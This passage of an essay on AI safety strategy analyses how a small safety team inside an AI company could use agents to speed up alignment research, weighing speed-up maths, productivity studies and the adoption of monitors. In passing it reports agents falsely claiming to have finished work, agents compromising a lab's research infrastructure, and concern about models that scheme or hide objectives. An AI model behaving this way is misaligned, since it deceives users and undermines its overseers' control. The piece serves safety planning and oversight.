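Shlegeris expects that, during the dangerous period, far more people who worry about misalignment will be outside the company than inside it. He wants them to do "exportable research", work that the ten can bring into the company and use. If one irresponsible company is clearly ahead, he thinks more careful rivals should perhaps prioritize safety research for the leader over reducing the risks of their own models. If several companies are about equal, he thinks safety staff at a careless one should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe there and leave research for the public good to people elsewhere.

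There is plenty of hardware outside the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025. Its median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, including chips from other makers. The outside share may shrink, since Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. Most of the outside chips are in use for other work, so outside researchers still need money to rent them.

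Outsiders don't need much compute for experiments on open models. At the prices above, $1 million pays for about 900 runs like those in August, again excluding the cost of monitors and scoring, or 25 of the week-long runs on larger models. Outsiders also bring people who can interpret the results, and a team of ten is even shorter of those people than of chips.

They could do slow preparatory work before the dangerous period starts, such as building and checking benchmarks, improving auditing tools such as Petri, and testing which repair methods still work on a different family of models. A method that works on five unrelated open models is more likely to work on a sixth than one developed and tested on a single model. Outsiders should also prefer techniques with small budgets, since the ten people may have only a few days of access to try them.

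Someone still has to make the method work on the company's own model. If a published paper leaves out settings, the team could lose a week. Outsiders can shorten this work by supplying working code and a quick check of whether the method suits a new model. For example, the label-correcting method in the April experiment worked only if the untrained student leaned clearly towards one answer or the other. Measuring that leaning first takes far less compute than retraining the model and finding no improvement.

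The team needs the newest internal model, not an open one, to study failures that appear only in more capable systems. If the team finds such a failure, it may be unable to tell anyone outside the company, because the details are confidential or the company prevents publication. One commenter on Shlegeris's post worried about this, and also thought that an irresponsible company might be sceptical of research done elsewhere. The team could try to reproduce the failure in an open model and ask permission to release only that model. Outsiders could then study the failure without learning anything about the company's system, although a smaller model may show the same behaviour for a different reason.

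## How far the team's output multiplies, and how fast

Even with enough chips and help from outside, the team's own people still have to choose questions and check answers. A simple model shows how much this holds them back. Let *p* be the share of the work that agents take over and *s* how many times faster they do it. Let *r* be the time people spend checking the result, as a fraction of the time the whole job used to take. Then

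speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* + *r*)

Suppose a research question used to take a researcher 100 hours. Agents now do 80% of the work 20 times faster, which takes them 4 hours. The researcher spends 20 hours on the rest and 10 hours checking the agents' work. The question now takes 34 hours, a speed-up of about 2.9. Infinitely fast agents would save only another 4 hours, raising the speed-up to 3.3.

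Without the term for checking, this is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. With infinitely fast agents, the same law gives the limit on Leike's plan to automate 99% of the work. Anthropic calls its experience a textbook example of the law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human code review became the constraint.

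| Change to the example | *p* | *s* | *r* | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Much slower agents | 80% | 5 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Much faster agents | 80% | 100 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Half the checking | 80% | 20 | 0.05 | 3.4 |
| Three times the checking | 80% | 20 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Half the remaining human work | 90% | 20 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Almost no remaining human work | 99% | 20 | 0.1 | 6.3 |

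Making the agents faster soon stops helping much. Giving them more of the work helps more, but by the last row checking takes 10 of the remaining 16 hours. If checking took 76 hours, the team would gain nothing. This could happen if people insisted on understanding every line of unfamiliar code.

The terms also affect one another. The work that people keep longest is mostly judgement, which is also the hardest to check. If agents took over half of the remaining work in the example and checking doubled as a result, the speed-up would stay at 2.9.

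According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. For a hundredfold speed-up, a task that used to take 100 hours would have to take one, including people's remaining work, the agents' time and the checking. A safety team could achieve that only by letting agents do nearly all the checking too.

### More experiments than answers

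The team can also run many agents at once. The researcher can work on another question while they run, so the 4 hours of waiting are no longer lost. Each question then takes 30 hours of the researcher's time, and the speed-up reaches its limit of 3.3. Adding more agents won't raise it further, although the number of experiments can keep growing until the team has no spare chips.

Suppose the original question needed ten experiments, so the 10 hours of checking averaged an hour each. If agents run 100 experiments and the researcher checks them all, the question takes 120 hours, longer than it did by hand. The researcher will check only some of them. The extra experiments may then make the answer more reliable, but the answer won't come much sooner.

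Many experiments can't run in parallel, because the result of one determines what to try next. And as the jailbreak runs showed, agents that do work in parallel tend to settle on the same method. The number of experiments is therefore a poor measure of a team's progress, though it is one of the easiest to collect.

### What developers gained

The best-known early measurement found that AI tools slowed developers down. From February to June 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (uncertainty range 2% to 39%). The result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed a great deal.

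METR (2026) described a second experiment, which began that August and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first now needed 18% less time with AI, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. New recruits needed 4% less time. Both uncertainty ranges included zero effect.

METR thinks these figures are unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long any one task took. The experiment was therefore worst at measuring the way of working a small safety team would depend on.

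Surveys give higher numbers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. People are not good at estimating how long their work would have taken without AI.

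Small mistakes matter in such surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR recommended a larger sample and more precise answer options.

### From code to releases

None of this measures how much more finished work people produce. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. The researchers combined public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tools. They estimated each tool's effect by comparing every adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when the tools were less widespread.

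Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps did not.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by the human work that comes after the code, such as reviewing it and preparing the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two start out equally important, such an elasticity gives

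output = (½ × *AI*⁻³ + ½ × *human*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Both inputs start at 1. If *AI* grows without limit while *human* stays at 1, output rises by only 26%.

This is far less than the 2.9 in the first example because the researcher there moves the saved hours to the remaining work, while here nobody reviews more than before. A safety team of ten can reorganise its week more easily than a whole industry can. But if members who enjoy building experiments keep building them with agents and nobody takes on more checking, the team's results will resemble those of the developers on GitHub.

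The study has limits as evidence about research. It covers mostly public projects and measures quality only indirectly. Developers who adopt new tools may also differ from those who don't in ways that matching can't remove. Still, these problems probably don't explain a gap as large as the one between 17 times the code and 1.3 times the releases.

### Measurements inside OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies have better information about research, though they are measuring their own products. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the total running time of agents in the company's research organisation with human labour, based on an eight-hour workday. In mid-August 2026, the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Before June, their total running time had been below the human total. Running time measures effort, so the ratio doesn't mean the company gets four times as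 much done.

OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, which means somebody had to be available. An intervention could be a single sentence or an hour of debugging, so the figure doesn't give *r* directly.

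Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. Its researchers each ran more experiments than ever before, but the company also had more compute, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents.

Using agents this way is expensive. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of model output a day at public prices, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A team of 20 working 250 days a year would spend $3 million at the median rate and $35 million at the higher one. The higher figure exceeds the smallest yearly budget worked out earlier, $24 million.

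Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages to rate how much of its research and development AI carries out, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). In August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. For more than 90% of the work, Claude at least did large parts of the task under close human direction. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

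These shares give a rough idea of *p*. If agents had taken over only the work Claude leads, *p* would be 26%. With *s* at 20 and checking reduced in proportion, the speed-up would be about 1.3. If *p* were 90%, the speed-up could be 4.1, but close human direction would use up much of that gain. A threefold speed-up therefore seems possible now for a skilled team, but somewhat generous as an average. It may soon be a realistic average if the share of work Claude leads keeps growing as it did this year.

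Some evidence suggests that agents are also getting better at making decisions. Anthropic compared Claude's choices about AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. This seems at odds with the poor judgement agents showed in the open-ended research trials, but choosing a project's next step is easier than running the whole project.

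A team of experts may get more from agents than most users do. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people usually decided what to do and Claude usually decided how. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Experts could simply be bringing larger tasks, but the finding suggests that ten alignment researchers would do better with agents than ten newcomers would.

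### The same agents for the rest of the company

A threefold speed-up for the safety team is less useful because the company's models are improving too. The capability researchers have the same agents, many more chips and the easier feedback that worried Chen and colleagues. OpenAI also writes that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace.

Suppose the safety team needs 12 months to prepare for the next model, and its colleagues need 12 months to build it. Agents make the safety work 2.9 times as fast. Capability work is easier to score, so agents do 90% of it and checking adds only 3%, which makes it 5.7 times as fast. The model is then ready in just over two months, but the safety team needs four, so it has done only half its preparation when the model arrives.

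The result changes if capability work has to wait for chips. Suppose half of the 12 months goes on training runs and queues that agents can't shorten. The model then takes about seven months, and the safety team finishes with almost three months to spare. So whether safety work gains on capability work depends on whether compute limits the capability researchers more than human judgement limits the safety team.

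Nobody has measured well how easily labour can replace experimental compute in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues mention one attempt, which was inconclusive. Agents could discover more efficient training methods, which would reduce the number of chips needed to train the same model. Much safety research also uses small models, so a shortage of chips holds it back less than other AI research.

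In one week of July 2026, safety took about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development, but about 12% of the compute for the part driven by AI. Safety researchers there don't seem to be slow to use agents, though they may have the larger share simply because they run fewer big training runs. Anthropic itself warned that compute is an imperfect measure of attention to safety, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. Anthropic also has a large safety staff, so a team of ten elsewhere should not expect the same share.

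### When better models speed up their own successors

The capability researchers' advantage could grow with every model, because a better model helps them build the next one faster. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of training compute stayed the same. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

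1. The return to research is how fast training methods become more efficient, relative to how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they take this as 1.
2. The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5, with capability measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. The response of research to capability is how much more effective research effort becomes when the index rises by one point.

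For the product to exceed 1, the third quantity must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. If Anthropic's staff have since become four times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% would have required a ninefold gain. A twofold gain, which is closer to what METR's survey found, would give about 4%.

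By this estimate, AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and think the response is rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. An average over the last 16 points could hide a much higher figure for the last two or three.

A small safety team has a problem even when the feedback loop is well below the threshold, because a weaker loop still makes each model arrive sooner and the companies keep adding researchers and chips. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's risk report, saying that it misses the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automates the research.

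Cunningham and colleagues also think progress may come in spurts, because agents will first speed up work that is easy to verify. Suppose two parts of model training use equal amounts of compute and agents can improve only one. Even if they cut that part's compute to zero, training would still need half the original amount, and progress would then stall until somebody improved the other part.

A stall in capability would give the safety team time to catch up, but the jump before it might leave the team very little time. Cunningham and colleagues warn that sudden increases in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place. The team's own progress will probably come in spurts too, as it quickly fixes faults it can measure and then works slowly on questions such as whether the new model is scheming.

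### Seventeen months, or several years

OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 17 months from now. It says it has already met its September 2026 goal of a research "intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. OpenAI's target and Clark's estimate both come from people at companies trying to build such systems. They know more than outsiders but also have reasons to be optimistic.

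The slower forecasts come partly from people outside these companies. In an August 2025 study by METR, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which counts both chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8%. Both groups answered before this year's rapid growth in the use of agents, and a tripling is a different event from the one Clark predicted, so the forecasts contradict each other less than they seem to.

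Several things could make progress slower than in the fast forecasts. Chips, data or investment might run short. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The companies might also choose to slow down. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

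A team of 20 has about 28 person-years of work before March 2028. A speed-up of 2.9 would raise that to roughly 80. If the date slipped by five years, the same team would have almost 130 person-years without any agents. Time therefore matters at least as much as the multiplier, and each month of delay becomes more valuable as agents improve.

The speed-up will probably not stay at 2.9. If it rose steadily from 2 to 6 over the 17 months, the team would do nearly half of its total work in the last six. In those months it would also need to test the newest model, write the safety assessment and persuade the company to act. It would make sense for the team to do the slow human work now, such as choosing measures and testing the review process, so that it has useful work ready for good agents when they arrive.

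Even a six-month warning would be useful. With a multiplier of 2.9, the team could do about as much research in that time as it would do in a year and a half without automated researchers. But that may still be too little for a problem that needs several rounds of experiments, each depending on the one before.

### Getting the company to use a result

This research makes the company's model safer only once somebody puts it into use. Suppose the team used to produce ten useful results a year and the company adopted five. With agents the team produces 29, but if colleagues elsewhere in the company have time to adopt only eight, the company adopts 1.6 times as many results as before. Agents can help by writing the code that connects a new measure to the company's systems, but colleagues still have to agree to the measure and work with it afterwards.

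Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* doubted that the ten would get their safety measures installed. One described a company where everyone moves on as soon as something just about works, so any change has to be worth the risk of breaking it. Someone replying to similar doubts argued that Google's unusually complicated production systems had shaped this view, and that the ten would mostly work on models used inside the company. Internal use makes some measures easier to install, though the company's researchers will notice anything that slows their agents.

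The commenter Rohin, who had similar doubts, made a partial exception for asynchronous monitoring, which reviews agents' actions afterwards so that nobody has to wait. He thought it would be even easier to introduce alongside analyses that the company wants for other reasons. Anthropic runs a large system of this kind, which flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most important cases to people. If each case took two hours to review, the 50 cases would fill the entire weekly review time of a team of ten, or half that of a team of 20.

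Monitoring that stops an action before it happens gives better protection but interrupts colleagues more. Anthropic's monitor checks every action by the agents on its main internal platform, usually within seconds. In August, it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions the company analysed, or over 21,000 in the month. A small team that introduced such a monitor would need to keep false alarms very rare, or its colleagues would soon ask to have it removed.

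Repairs that consist only of training data, like Sonnet 5's repair of the early Opus 4.8, are also fairly easy to adopt, because a company can add the examples to its existing training. A repair that needs a new training method gives the training staff something else to maintain.

The easiest measures to get adopted are those that improve the product. Another commenter on Shlegeris's post gave the example of catching jailbreaks. Stopping agents from claiming to have finished work they haven't done would be at least as attractive, because customers already complain about this. Reducing the risk of scheming lacks this appeal because a scheming model may be very pleasant to use.

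Some results will remain expensive for the company to act on, whatever the team does. If an audit suggests that the new model has a hidden objective, the company may have to delay the model or repeat part of its training. The ten can't force the company to do either, but an incident can quickly change what it will accept. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. It restored the service with much stricter rules and paused some training for two weeks.

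OpenAI's figures also suggest that restricting one model can disrupt work less than colleagues fear. In August, new security rules for its Astra model cut the compute used for that class of model by a further 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The safety team could use this to argue for restricting a suspicious model while the rest of the company carries on. It should design and test the restriction before an incident, because colleagues may be willing to listen for only a few weeks afterward.
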